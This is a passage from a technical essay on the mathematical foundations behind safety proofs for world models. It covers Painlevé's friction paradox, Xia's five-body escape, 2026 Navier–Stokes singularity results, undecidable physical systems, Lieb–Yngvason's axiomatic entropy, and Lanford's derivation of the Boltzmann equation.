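Here *a* is the upward acceleration of the tip, *q* is what that acceleration would be without the table, and θ is the angle between the rod and the table. The table can't pull, so *N* is never negative. The tip can't enter the table, so *a* is never negative. The table doesn't push on a tip that is lifting off, so at least one of *N* and *a* is zero.

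When *p* is positive, exactly one pair of values meets these rules. But with an angle of about 63 degrees and μ = 1.5, *p* is −0.2, and pushing harder on the tip drives it down faster. If the rod isn't rotating, *q* is −9.8 and the equation becomes *a* = −9.8 − 0.2*N*. No permitted *N* keeps the tip out of the table, so there is no solution. If the rod is rotating fast enough to make *q* = 2, there are two solutions. The tip can lift off with *N* = 0, or keep sliding with *N* = 10 newtons, which makes *a* zero.

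For a uniform rod, this happens only if the coefficient of friction μ is above 4/3, which is higher than for most dry materials. It can happen with less friction in unevenly weighted bodies and jointed arms.

Real chalk catches and hops, leaving a dotted line. Both the tip and the board deform slightly, and the force between them grows very quickly until the tip stops. The engineer Léon Lecornu suggested in 1905 that rigid-body mechanics could imitate this with an infinite force that lasts for an instant, so that the speed jumps although nothing has collided. In 1998 the mathematician David Stewart proved that Painlevé's problem always has a solution if such jumps are allowed, but he did not prove that the solution is unique.

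Robot simulators avoid the paradox by changing the equations. Many compute the total push over a short time step instead of the force at each instant. This total can remain finite even when the force would not, and the resulting problem has a solution under mild conditions. MuJoCo, which many researchers use to train robots, lets bodies sink slightly into each other and calculates the contact forces by solving an optimization problem with exactly one solution. Both methods return a motion in states where the rigid model has none or two, so a simulation that runs is not evidence that the rigid equations behind a proof are consistent.

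For an arm of known shape this is manageable. An engineer can measure μ, compute *p* for every posture in which the arm might touch something, and add the assumption that *p* is positive. If *p* is not positive in one of those postures, the model needs an elastic contact, and someone has to measure its stiffness.

### Escape to infinity in finite time

In 1992 the mathematician Zhihong Xia published a proof that five point masses, attracting each other only by Newton's law of gravity, can fly infinitely far apart in a finite time without colliding. Four of the bodies form two pairs that orbit in parallel planes, and the fifth shuttles between the pairs. Xia showed how to time its arrivals so that each encounter throws it back faster and makes the pair recoil outwards. The crossings therefore take less and less time, even though the distances grow. If each took half as long as the last, infinitely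 many of them would fit into twice the duration of the first.

The energy for this comes from the pairs, whose members draw ever closer together. Point masses can release energy without limit because their potential energy, −*Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*, has no lowest value as *r* shrinks to zero. Run backward in time, the same solution has five bodies arriving from infinitely far away, so even a complete list of what exists at one moment need not rule out bodies that arrive later.

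Satellite operators don't worry about Xia's motion, because real bodies collide before they get close enough to produce it, and nothing travels faster than light. A simple assumption rules it out, namely that the centres of two bodies never come closer than the sum of their radii. This assumption is easy to check.

### The Navier–Stokes singularities of 2026

For fluids, the corresponding question stayed open much longer. The Navier–Stokes equations are Newton's second law for a fluid that fills space continuously. For an incompressible fluid of constant density they read

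∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid moving with velocity *u*. The right side is the sum of the push from differences in pressure *p*, the smoothing effect of viscosity ν, and any outside force *f*. The second equation means the fluid can't be squeezed into a smaller volume.

In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist for all time in a generalized sense, which allows velocities that are not smooth. He left open whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. The generalized solutions are also not always unique. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* cites Albritton, Brué and Colombo, who constructed different solutions of this kind that start from rest under the same force. This is rather like the ball on the dome, although their force is singular at the starting time.

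In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling the question of smoothness. Its official statement lists four alternatives, and a proof of any one is enough. Under A and B, a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth if no outside force acts on it, either in infinite space (A) or in a periodic box (B). Under C and D, smoothness can break down in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

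In September 2026, an OpenAI system of about 10,000 cooperating AI agents proved C and D. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, acting only within a bounded region and for a limited time, that makes the highest speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound as time 1 approaches. Until time 1, the fluid's velocity is smooth, it moves only within a bounded region, and its kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit. No smooth solution with bounded energy therefore exists for all time under that force.

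The force *f* has the same role as the invented force that let a parked car fly. OpenAI's paper points out that one can choose any incompressible flow and define *f* as whatever makes the equation balance. If the flow becomes infinitely fast, that *f* will normally become infinite too, and it would not be surprising for an infinite force to cause an infinite speed. The achievement was to find a flow whose separate terms become infinite but cancel so precisely that *f* stays smooth right through time 1.

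That flow is a vortex in which fluid spirals inwards and leaves along the axis. With time τ left, the radius of its core is proportional to τ^(1/2) and its speed to τ^(−1/2−*h*), where *h* is a fixed number below 1/100. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 10,000, the core becomes 100 times thinner and slightly more than 100 times faster. Its energy drops by a factor of at least 75, because so little fluid is still involved. A limit on energy therefore doesn't limit the speed here, although it did for the ball on the dome. By itself, the vortex would need an infinite force in the ring where it joins the calmer fluid around it. The outside force starts tiny pulses in that ring, and the flow amplifies them. The pulses carry momentum across the ring and cancel the infinite part of the force.

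The system also produced a version of the proof in Lean, software that checks every step of a formally written proof. Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, disputes that the Lean text matches the prose. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, gave their own self-contained proof and showed that the force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start.

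It can't be zero, at least for this kind of vortex. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026), in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, proved that such flows stay smooth if the force is real analytic in space. A real analytic function is one whose values in any small region determine it everywhere else. A force of zero qualifies, but a nonzero force that vanishes outside a bounded region does not. Many specialists therefore regarded the force as a loophole. "The most important problem is unsolved", the mathematician Luis Silvestre said in September, as quoted by Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*

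The version with a force is arguably more relevant to a safety proof, because a pump or a propeller enters a world model's equations as a force. A theorem about every smooth input has to cover the contrived ones too. Assuming that the force is real analytic would exclude this vortex, but no measurement could tell whether a pump's force meets that assumption, because every smooth force of this kind has real analytic forces arbitrarily close to it.

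On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof, produced largely with AI, that removes the force. According to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026), the starting flow in their result is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded region. The mathematician Terence Tao describes the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first step is to find numerically an approximate solution that is discretely self-similar, meaning it repeats itself at ever smaller scales. The second is to show, with rigorous estimates, that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao expected this to need more work before it became a properly written proof.

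The Lean text of the unforced proof is roughly 600,000 lines long, but it assumes that a particular numerical profile exists, as Faisal (2026) reported the next day in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*. Alpöge and Buckmaster had so far published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that certifies this profile, and promised to release the file soon. By then, Lean had publicly checked only that a singularity follows if the profile exists. On 27 November Lei and Ren still described the result as announced.

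The same question has a more settled answer for a fluid without viscosity, which the Euler equations describe. While working toward the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI's agents found a singularity in these equations that forms without any force. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026), by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, gives a human-readable proof, which also has a Lean version.

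### What the singularity means for water

Water never moves infinitely fast, so the equations stop describing it at a singularity. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) makes this point and adds that one would then have to follow individual particles.

The equations stop describing water accurately long before the speed becomes infinite. Pressure falls towards the centre of a vortex, and in water at atmospheric pressure, speeds of only 10 to 15 metres per second can lower it enough to form bubbles of vapour, which the equations don't include. They also treat water as incompressible, which is a poor approximation near the speed of sound, about 1,500 metres per second. If speed times radius stayed about equal to the kinematic viscosity of water, a vortex at that speed would be about a nanometre across, the width of a few molecules.

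Engineers were therefore calm about the news. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Florian Schaefer of New York University tells Kovac that the equations describe the physics well enough within a "regime of validity". Kovac adds that the scenario is almost certainly too contrived to be directly relevant to any real system.

Nobody can now justify a limit on the speed in a pipe by assuming that every smooth flow under a smooth force stays smooth. The proof has to be limited to cases where mathematicians have shown that the flow stays smooth, such as two-dimensional flow, or three-dimensional flow that starts slowly enough relative to its viscosity and has no outside force. Otherwise, the proof has to assume a maximum speed, and a monitor has to detect when the real flow exceeds it.

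### Motions that no algorithm can predict

Equations can also be well-posed and still leave questions that no computer program can answer. The reason comes from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the computation ever stops.

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving through a three-dimensional landscape of forces can carry out any computation. The digits of its starting position encode a program and its data. The forces stretch and fold the space of possible positions so that each pass reads a digit, changes it and moves on to the next, as a computer does. The particle enters a certain region if and only if the program stops. A method that could decide for every starting point whether the particle ever enters that region would also decide whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible. This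 holds even though the particle's future is fully determined and its starting position can be known exactly. Most safety specifications likewise require that a system never enter a certain region.

Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas did the same with a fluid in 2021, constructing a steady flow without viscosity in which the path of a speck of dust can carry out any computation. The flow is in a curved three-dimensional space whose geometry they designed for the purpose. Later work constructed such flows in ordinary space, but they have infinite energy.

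Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that the standard question of whether a quantum material has a spectral gap is undecidable too. The gap is the energy needed to lift the material out of its lowest-energy state, in the limit of an infinitely large sample. Whether it is zero affects how the material behaves at low temperatures. They described a family of flat lattices in which only neighbouring particles interact, and built a computation into each lattice's lowest-energy state, so that the presence of a gap depends on whether the computation stops. So for some of these lattices, even given a complete list of the forces between the particles, the usual axioms of mathematics imply neither that there is a gap nor that there isn't.

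An engineer can reply that these results are about whole families of cases, while a proof only has to cover one machine, which the designer can choose because it is easy to analyse. The constructions are also sensitive to noise. If Moore's particle reads one decimal digit per step from a coordinate one metre long, the tenth digit already represents a distance about the size of an atom, so noise would erase the program almost at once. Many questions about whether something ever happens also become answerable when the specification covers only the next hour.

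The designer often doesn't need to predict the motion. The robot arm's limit of 40 newtons came from its energy alone. Once the motor is off, the sum of the arm's kinetic energy and the energy in the spring never increases, and friction only lowers it. The limit therefore holds at all times for every solution of the equations of motion. Much of practical verification consists of choosing machines for which someone can find such a quantity.

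This reply is convincing for arms, lifts and autopilots, where the designer controls most of what the model contains. It is weaker where the designer doesn't control the surroundings, and weaker still for an AI system that writes and runs its own programs. Such a system is a general-purpose computer, so no method can decide in every case whether it will ever take a given action, unless the designer limits which programs it may run or for how long.

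## Thermodynamics: how a physical quantity was defined from axioms

The robot arm's specification limits force because its world model has no term for injury. Physicists once had a similar problem with heat. People could tell hot from cold long before anyone could define temperature exactly. Entropy, which Coleman and Noll used to restrict the laws of materials, was even harder to define, and physicists argued about it throughout the twentieth century. In the 1990s two mathematical physicists derived both quantities from axioms that describe which changes of state are possible and don't mention heat, temperature or entropy.

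### The second law and its imaginary engines

Thermodynamics, the study of heat and work, began with steam engines. Its second law has several versions. In Rudolf Clausius's version, no process can have the transfer of heat from a colder body to a hotter one as its only result. In Lord Kelvin's version, no process can have the cooling of a body and the production of work as its only results. A ship powered only by cooling the sea would conserve energy but violate Kelvin's version.

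Textbooks usually get from these statements to entropy by way of an ideal engine, the Carnot cycle. A gas in a cylinder takes heat *Q*₁ from a hot body at absolute temperature *T*₁ and passes heat *Q*₂ to a cold body at *T*₂, moving infinitely slowly and without friction. For such an engine

*Q*₁/*T*₁ = *Q*₂/*T*₂,

and the difference *Q*₁ − *Q*₂ comes out as work. Between boiling water and melting ice, the ideal engine turns 27 per cent of the heat into work, and no real engine can do better. Clausius defined the change in entropy between two states as the sum of *Q*/*T* over the steps of any ideal path between them, and argued that every such path gives the same sum.

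Nobody has ever built an engine like this, and the argument uses "heat" and "hotter" without defining them. Lieb and Yngvason, in *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1999), also object that most derivations use calculus, which assumes that a substance's properties vary smoothly, although some of them jump when water boils. Uffink's *Bluff your way in the Second Law of Thermodynamics* collects older complaints. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to clarify the law, but its 1891 report settled nothing. Truesdell, who also disliked Suppes's mechanics, wrote that he had tried seven times in thirty years to follow Clausius's argument, and that it had "blanked and gravelled" him each time.

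### Carathéodory's principle

In 1909 the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory based the second law on a statement about states instead of engines. He described a system by thermal coordinates, such as temperature or energy, and by coordinates that give its shape, such as volume. He called a process adiabatic if the container shields its contents from everything except movements of the walls, and he counted a stirrer as part of the walls. His principle is that every state has other states arbitrarily close to it that no adiabatic process can reach from it. For example, stirring water in a closed thermos flask warms it, but no movement of the walls can leave it slightly cooler at the same volume.

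The principle leads to entropy through a fact about heat. In a slow change, the heat supplied in a small step is *dQ* = *dU* + *p dV*, where *U* is the energy, *p* the pressure and *V* the volume. The total depends on the route, so a body doesn't contain a definite amount of heat. For *n* moles of an ideal gas with constant heat capacity *C*, the formula becomes

*dQ* = *C dT* + (*nRT*/*V*) *dV*,

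where *R* is the gas constant. Dividing by *T* gives

*dQ*/*T* = (*C*/*T*) *dT* + (*nR*/*V*) *dV*.

Now one term depends only on the temperature and the other only on the volume. Their sum along any route is the change in a single function, *S* = *C* ln *T* + *nR* ln *V*, the entropy of the gas. Mathematicians call 1/*T* an integrating factor.

The physicist Max Born pointed out in 1921 that when a state has only two coordinates, practically every formula for *dQ* has an integrating factor. With three coordinates there may be none, and parallel parking shows why. A car's position and direction take three numbers to describe. The car can't slide sideways, but a driver can still get it into any nearby position by driving back and forth with the wheels turned. If slow adiabatic changes worked like that, an engineer could reach every neighbouring state by moving the pistons in the right order.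 Carathéodory's principle rules this out. Carathéodory proved that slow adiabatic changes must then keep the state on one surface, and that such surfaces fill the space of states in layers. Numbering the layers gives a function *S* with *dQ* = *T dS*, and further conditions fix *T* and *S* up to a choice of units.

The theorem covers only what Carathéodory called simple systems, which have a single thermal coordinate and no internal friction when they change slowly. He also required each unreachable state to have a small region of unreachable states around it, since no measurement is exact. Born left this requirement out of his popular account, and most later authors copied him. Uffink shows that the shortened version is too weak. For example, if one number counts as unreachable from another whenever their difference is irrational, every number has unreachable numbers arbitrarily close to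 it, as the shortened version requires, but nothing resembling entropy follows.

Max Planck rejected Carathéodory's approach in 1926 as "an artificial and unnecessary complication". He objected that nobody can examine arbitrarily small neighbourhoods of a state. This seems unfair, because Planck's own use of calculus made equally untestable assumptions about small scales. His better objection was that Carathéodory's principle doesn't specify which neighbouring states are out of reach, so it would also hold in a world where heat turned freely into work and friction never warmed anything. Carathéodory conceded that only experience can settle in which direction the unreachable states lie.

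Uffink illustrates the same weakness by swapping the words "heat" and "work" throughout the theory of a fluid. The formulas still hold, with pressure in place of temperature and volume in place of entropy. But Clausius's law becomes the claim that a fluid at low pressure can never do work on one at high pressure, which is false because a lever makes this possible.

The mathematics also had a gap. In 1960 Bernstein pointed out that the principle guarantees an entropy only in a small region around each state, and that these local functions need not combine into one that covers all the states. Suppose the states lie around a cylinder and each adiabatic process moves the state a little way clockwise. The states just anticlockwise are unreachable in one process, so the principle holds, and in any small region the angle serves as an entropy. But a series of processes can lead all the way round,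 so no single function can rank all the states. Carathéodory did not assume that two adiabatic processes in a row make a third. In 1968 Boyling found a subtler failure in a space of states without a hole.

### Accessibility as the only primitive

Lieb and Yngvason start from a relation between equilibrium states, which no longer change when left alone. A state *Y* is adiabatically accessible from a state *X*, written *X* ≺ *Y*, if *X* can be turned into *Y* using any device and a weight, where the device must return to its initial state but the weight may end up higher or lower. The process need not be slow. It can even involve smashing the system with a hammer, provided the system then settles into equilibrium.

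Water at 50 °C is accessible from the same water at 20 °C, because a falling weight can drive a paddle that stirs and warms it. The reverse is impossible, because cooling the water requires warming something else, and then the height of the weight is not the only change in the surroundings. Planck had already seen that a definition of this kind does not need to distinguish heat from work. Robin Giles built a theory on a similar relation in a 1964 book that Lieb and Yngvason consider badly neglected.

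The axioms also use two operations. One can set two systems side by side, which gives the state (*X*, *Y*), and one can take *t* times as much of a substance in the same condition, which gives the state *tX*. There are six axioms about the order of states:

- Every state is accessible from itself.
- If *X* ≺ *Y* and *Y* ≺ *Z*, then *X* ≺ *Z*.
- If *X* ≺ *X*′ and *Y* ≺ *Y*′, then (*X*, *Y*) ≺ (*X*′, *Y*′).
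- If *X* ≺ *Y*, then *tX* ≺ *tY* for every positive *t*.
- For *t* between 0 and 1, one can split *X* into *tX* and (1 − *t*)*X*, and put the parts together again.
- If (*X*, ε*Z*₀) ≺ (*Y*, ε*Z*₁) for some states *Z*₀ and *Z*₁ and arbitrarily small amounts ε, then *X* ≺ *Y*.

The last axiom, stability, means that a grain of dust can't make an impossible change possible. It implies that if *X* can be turned into *Y* with a helper *Z* that comes back unchanged, then *X* ≺ *Y* holds without *Z*. If *X* is cut into a thousand equal parts, then by scaling, a thousandth of *Z* is enough to convert one part. Since it comes back unchanged, it can then convert each of the others in turn. The same works for a million parts and a millionth of *Z*. An arbitrarily small helper is therefore enough, so by stability *X* can be turned into *Y* without any helper.

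Uffink notes that some of these axioms almost follow from the meaning of the relation, while others are real restrictions. For example, two pieces of plutonium can be harmless apart but explode when put together, which violates the axiom about splitting and recombining. The axioms are perhaps best read as defining what a thermodynamic system is.

### The entropy of water at 50 °C

Constructing entropy requires one more assumption, the comparison property. For any two states with the same material composition, at least one must be accessible from the other. This must hold when the substance is divided into two separate portions as well as when it is in one piece.

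Choose two reference states *X*₀ and *X*₁ such that *X*₀ ≺ *X*₁ but not the reverse. For a state *X* between them, the entropy is

*S*(*X*) = the largest λ for which ((1 − λ)*X*₀, λ*X*₁) ≺ *X*.

So *S*(*X*) is the largest fraction of the material that can start in the upper reference state, with the rest in the lower one, if all of it is to end up in state *X*.

One kilogram of water at 50 °C can be made from liquid water at two reference temperatures, 0 °C and 100 °C. The aim is to find how much of the kilogram can start at 100 °C, treating the specific heat as constant. If the two portions are mixed, half a kilogram must start at 100 °C. That portion can be larger if an engine runs between the hot and cold water, lifting a weight as it brings them to the same temperature. The energy that lifts the weight leaves the water, so the water still ends at 50 °C.

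With the best possible engine, the heat leaving the hot portion divided by its temperature equals, at every moment, the heat entering the cold portion divided by its temperature. This keeps the quantity λ ln *T*(hot) + (1 − λ) ln *T*(cold) constant. At the start it is λ ln 373.15 + (1 − λ) ln 273.15, and at the end, when both portions are at 50 °C, it is ln 323.15. Solving for λ gives

λ = ln(323.15/273.15) / ln(373.15/273.15) ≈ 0.168/0.312 ≈ 0.54.

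The kilogram can therefore start as about 539 grams at 100 °C and 461 grams at 0 °C. If poured together, they would reach nearly 54 °C. The engine removes the extra energy, about 16 kilojoules, which would lift a 100-kilogram weight 17 metres.

This calculation uses absolute temperatures, but the definition doesn't need them, because it depends only on which changes are possible. Lieb and Yngvason prove that every function that ranks the states correctly and adds up across portions agrees with this one, except for the choice of zero and unit. An engineer can therefore measure heat capacities in the ordinary way instead of building the engine. Steam tables give water an entropy of 0.704 kilojoules per kilogram per degree at 50 °C and 1.307 at 100 °C, counted from the freezing point, and the ratio is again 0.54.

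Without the comparison property, no single number could describe which changes are possible. Suppose the only permitted operations were stirring and direct contact. The largest λ would fall to 0.5, since no energy could leave the water. The smallest λ for which water at 50 °C can be turned into the two reference portions is also 0.54 with an ideal heat pump. With only stirring and contact it would be 1, because no part of the water could get colder than 50 °C and the whole kilogram would have to be heated to 100 °C. A kilogram at 50 °C could then be neither turned into nor made from a kilogram with 70 per cent at 100 °C and the rest at 0 °C, so the comparison property would fail.

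When comparison holds, entropy is also additive. However two bodies interact, a change of the pair is possible exactly when the sum of their entropies does not fall. One body's entropy may therefore fall if the other's rises by at least as much. Lieb and Yngvason remark that without additivity, engineers would have to rewrite the steam tables for every new steam engine.

Temperature comes last. Its inverse is the rate at which entropy rises when energy enters at constant volume:

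1/*T* = ∂*S*/∂*U*.

A joule of heat adds 37 per cent more entropy to a kilogram of water at 0 °C than to one at 100 °C, so moving a joule from the hot water to the cold raises the total entropy. Moving it back would lower the total, which is why the one-way flow of heat, Clausius's starting point, is now a theorem.

The everyday notion of hotness has thus become an exact quantity. This was possible because it rests on the yes-or-no question of whether one state is accessible from another, which a laboratory can test. The question is definite enough that *Deep learning of thermodynamic laws from microscopic dynamics* (2025) uses it as the target for a neural network, which is to learn the answer from microscopic data without being taught any thermodynamics. It is much less clear that harm has a basis of this kind.

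### Deriving comparison from pressure and a copper thread

Giles and others had taken comparison as an axiom, but Lieb and Yngvason did not find it obvious enough. Cold hydrogen and oxygen can be turned into hot water, and so can ice. But turning the cold gases into ice, or ice into the gases, depends on finding the right machinery, and they ask what would happen if no process for splitting water existed. They therefore derive comparison from further axioms, which takes up most of their work.

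The derivation begins with simple systems, defined here as those with one energy coordinate and one or more work coordinates, such as volume. The states accessible from a state *X* form a region in the diagram of energy against volume. One axiom states that combining two portions of a substance can produce the state with their total energy and total volume. It follows that the region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its states. A point on that line can be reached by splitting the system in state *X*, bringing each part to one of the two states, and combining the parts.

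Another axiom is that from every state some change is irreversible. This puts *X* on the edge of its own region, so there are inaccessible states right next to it, and Carathéodory's principle becomes a consequence. The edge must also have a definite slope at *X*, which gives the pressure *P*. Along the edge,

*dU*/*dV* = −*P*(*U*, *V*),

which is the equation for slow compression in a thermos flask. Lieb and Yngvason, in *A Guide to Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a shorter account of the same theory, assume that the pressure satisfies a local Lipschitz condition, the kind that Norton's dome violates. As in mechanics, this leaves only one solution through each point, so the edges of two regions can't cross. Together with a technical axiom that each edge is connected, this makes the regions nest inside one another like Russian dolls. Of any two states, one therefore lies in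 the region of the other.

The entropy formula needs more than this, because it compares one state with two separate portions. The added step is to connect two systems with a copper thread until they reach equilibrium. Energy can then move between them, so the pair has a single energy coordinate and counts as a simple system. Further axioms are that one can cut the thread again without loss, and that two systems in equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other.

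The theory also requires that for every state *X* there are two states in thermal equilibrium with each other, such that *X* can be reached irreversibly from the first and the second can be reached irreversibly from *X*. For a gas, these could be a compressed and an expanded state at the same temperature. Portions of the two, joined by the thread, form a simple system, and so do two portions of *X*. All states of a simple system are comparable, so the combined portions are comparable with *X*, as the formula requires.

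The theory's sixteenth axiom deals with mixing and chemical reactions, where the result is weaker. Lieb and Yngvason prove that entropy never falls when one substance turns into another, but not that every such change that would raise the entropy is possible.

The central argument is pure logic about an ordering, so it is a natural candidate for a proof assistant. Recent formalizations have dealt with related theorems about quantum information. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) covers a theorem about how reliably quantum states can be told apart. *Lean-Quantum* (2026) provides a library for entropy inequalities, and its proofs have explicit intermediate hypotheses so that other proofs can reuse them. Checking the logic of classical thermodynamics in this way would make its dependence on each axiom explicit, but it would not show that a given piece of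 matter satisfies the axioms.

### Systems that the axioms leave out

Much of what the theory leaves out fails the axioms about scaling and splitting. One can't halve an atom or a DNA molecule and get half as much of the same thing. Stars fail them too, because gravity makes two suns together very different from one sun twice as big. Lieb and Yngvason think one could still assign a star an entropy by measuring its effect on a standard body, but they would then have to assume comparison, and the entropy would no longer grow in proportion to size.

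Surface effects are a milder problem. Splitting a round drop into two equal drops increases the surface area by 26 per cent, and creating new surface takes energy. This energy is negligible for a litre of water but not for a droplet a few nanometres across. Lieb and Yngvason say their kind of scaling can accommodate surface effects, but it can't do so by treating half a tiny drop as a smaller drop with the same properties. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) raises a related difficulty, that the usual statistical entropy may add up only approximately when a system's parts are correlated.

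Uffink calls the theory "true progress" but disputes some possible interpretations of it. Planck had claimed that every process in nature increases the total entropy. The theorem is much weaker, establishing only that if two comparable states differ in entropy, some irreversible process leads from the lower-entropy state to the higher. Other processes between the same two states may well be reversible. The six order axioms and the comparison property would also remain true if the ordering of states were reversed. For this reason, among others, he thinks the second law has little to do with the direction of time.

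His most troublesome objection concerns the definition of accessibility, which requires the device to return to its initial state. The device can be anything, including things thermodynamics can't describe, so the theory can't be used to determine whether it has returned. This isn't a concern for a paddle wheel and a weight, but if the device has a memory or a worn bearing, someone has to decide which changes count as a failure to return.

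### Entropy away from equilibrium

The restriction to equilibrium is the most serious, since a flame, a running engine and a living body are all far from it. In *The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states*, Lieb and Yngvason (2013) tried to extend their definition and found that it generally gives a range instead of a number. For a state *X* out of equilibrium, let *S*₋ be the highest entropy of any equilibrium state that can be turned into *X*, and *S*₊ the lowest entropy of any equilibrium state that *X* can turn into. Any function that agrees with ordinary entropy at equilibrium and never falls in an adiabatic change must have a value at *X* between *S*₋ and *S*₊.

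Their example is a pair of identical copper blocks with a thin layer of glue between them. Suppose one block is at 0 °C and the other at 100 °C, and the only permitted operations are rubbing the blocks and letting heat pass through the glue. The warmest equilibrium state that can be turned into this one has both blocks at 0 °C, and rubbing one block heats it to 100 °C. Left alone, the blocks settle at 50 °C. The entropy of the pair could therefore be anything from its value with both blocks at 0 °C to its value with both at 50 °C.

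If someone can separate the blocks and run an ideal engine between them, both blocks end up at 46 °C, and running the engine backwards restores the original temperature difference. The range then shrinks to a single value. But if the glue is permanent, heat leaks through it while the engine runs, so some of the range remains. How much remains depends on how well the glue conducts heat compared with the engine's connections.

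Lieb and Yngvason prove that entropy is unique exactly when every non-equilibrium state can be turned into some equilibrium state and back. An influential engineering textbook by Gyftopoulos and Beretta assumes the equivalent comparison property for all states, and so obtains a single entropy for all of them. Lieb and Yngvason have no rigorous proof that this assumption is false, but they find it highly implausible for a state that depends on a strong flow of heat, because one would have to switch the flow on and off without loss.

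The two bounds are still useful because they set upper and lower limits on how much work anyone could extract from a state in surroundings at a given temperature. But even these bounds apply only to states that people can prepare repeatedly. Lieb and Yngvason doubt that an exploding bomb has a meaningful entropy, though it may have a definite energy.

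## Deriving fluid laws from colliding particles

A gas in motion is out of equilibrium, so the axioms of thermodynamics don't determine most of its behaviour. Engineers predict that behaviour with fluid equations such as Navier–Stokes. Hilbert asked for a derivation of fluid laws from colliding molecules, and one now exists for one idealized gas. The conditions under which it holds matter for world models, because nearly every world model relies on similar but unproved links between levels of description.

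### Replacing a detailed description by a coarse one

A cubic metre of room air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. Storing a position and a velocity for each would take more than 10²⁷ bytes, while a fluid model with one cell per cubic millimetre needs about 40 gigabytes. World models therefore mix levels of description, using fine detail only where it is needed.

A safety proof can rely on the coarse level if someone has bounded its error. Suppose a ventilation duct can bear an overpressure of 1,000 pascals, and the fluid model never underestimates the pressure by more than 50. A proof that the modelled overpressure stays below 950 pascals then also shows that the actual overpressure stays below 1,000.

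A limit theorem shows only that the error shrinks to zero as the molecules become smaller and more numerous. Real molecules have a fixed size, and the theorem may not give the error at that size.

### From hard spheres to the Boltzmann equation

Hilbert's route begins with *N* identical balls of diameter ε in a container one unit wide. They move in straight lines until two of them touch and bounce apart without losing energy. If ω is the direction of the line between their centres, a collision changes the velocities *v* and *v*₁ to

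*v*′ = *v* − ((*v* − *v*₁)·ω)ω and *v*₁′ = *v*₁ + ((*v* − *v*₁)·ω)ω.

When two balls collide, they swap the parts of their velocities that lie along the line joining their centers and keep the rest, which conserves momentum and energy. Suppes's axioms left out sudden jumps in velocity like these. Even with the jumps, the equations have exactly one solution for almost every starting state, and the exceptions, such as those in which three balls meet at the same instant, have probability zero.

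In 1872 Boltzmann replaced the list of balls by a density *f*(*t*, *x*, *v*), which describes what share of the balls is near position *x* with a velocity near *v*. His equation is

∂*f*/∂*t* + *v*·∇*f* = α ∫∫ (*f*′*f*₁′ − *f* *f*₁) ((*v* − *v*₁)·ω)₊ dω d*v*₁.

The left side follows the balls as they drift. On the right, *f* *f*₁ counts the collisions that knock a ball out of velocity *v*, and *f*′*f*₁′ counts those that knock one into it. The factor with the plus sign excludes pairs moving apart and gives more weight to pairs approaching quickly. The number α is the collision rate.

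The products rely on Boltzmann's main assumption, called molecular chaos, that two balls about to collide are statistically independent. Without it, multiplying *f* by *f*₁ would not give the right number of colliding pairs. The assumption is not one of Newton's laws, and every collision could undermine it, because afterwards each ball's velocity depends on the other's.

In 1958 the mathematician Harold Grad identified a limit in which the assumption might hold. A ball moving at unit speed sweeps out a tube with a cross-section of about ε², so it hits about *N*ε² others per unit of time. In Grad's limit, now called the kinetic limit, *N* goes to infinity and ε goes to zero while α = *N*ε² stays fixed. Each ball keeps colliding at the same rate, but the total volume of the balls, roughly *N*ε³ = αε, goes to zero. Two balls that have collided are then very unlikely to meet again, because they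 are so small.

### From the Boltzmann equation to fluids

In the second step, the hydrodynamic limit, the collision rate α goes to infinity. The mean free path, the average distance a ball travels between collisions, then becomes negligible compared with the container.

Multiplying the Boltzmann equation by 1, by each component of *v*, and by |*v*|², then integrating each product over all velocities, gives five equations. Their right sides are zero because collisions don't change the number of balls or their total momentum or energy. These are the five balance equations of continuum mechanics, which are ten equations short of describing any material.

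Frequent collisions supply the rest. They push the velocities at each point towards a bell curve,

*f* = ρ(2π*T*)^(−3/2) exp(−|*v* − *u*|²/2*T*),

which depends only on the density ρ, the average velocity *u* and the temperature *T*. With this distribution, the internal force is a pressure ρ*T* that is equal in all directions, and no heat flows. These are the missing constitutive relations, and they turn the balance equations into the Euler equations for a compressible gas. Slight departures from the bell curve produce viscosity and the conduction of heat. For this gas, then, a mathematician can compute from the collision rule what an engineer would otherwise have to measure.

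### Lanford's theorem and its short time

Oscar Lanford proved the first step in 1975, but his result covers only a very short span of time. He wrote the density as a sum over collision histories, each of which specifies which balls hit each other, back to the start. In the kinetic limit, the histories in which balls already linked by earlier collisions collide contribute nothing, and the others add up to the solution of the Boltzmann equation.

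Gallagher, Saint-Raymond and Texier, who completed Lanford's argument, report in *From Newton to Boltzmann* that the sum converges only for a fraction of the average time before a ball's first collision. In room air, a molecule collides about once every ten-billionth of a second. Fluid behavior requires each molecule to collide many times, so Lanford's theorem covers too short a time for it to emerge.

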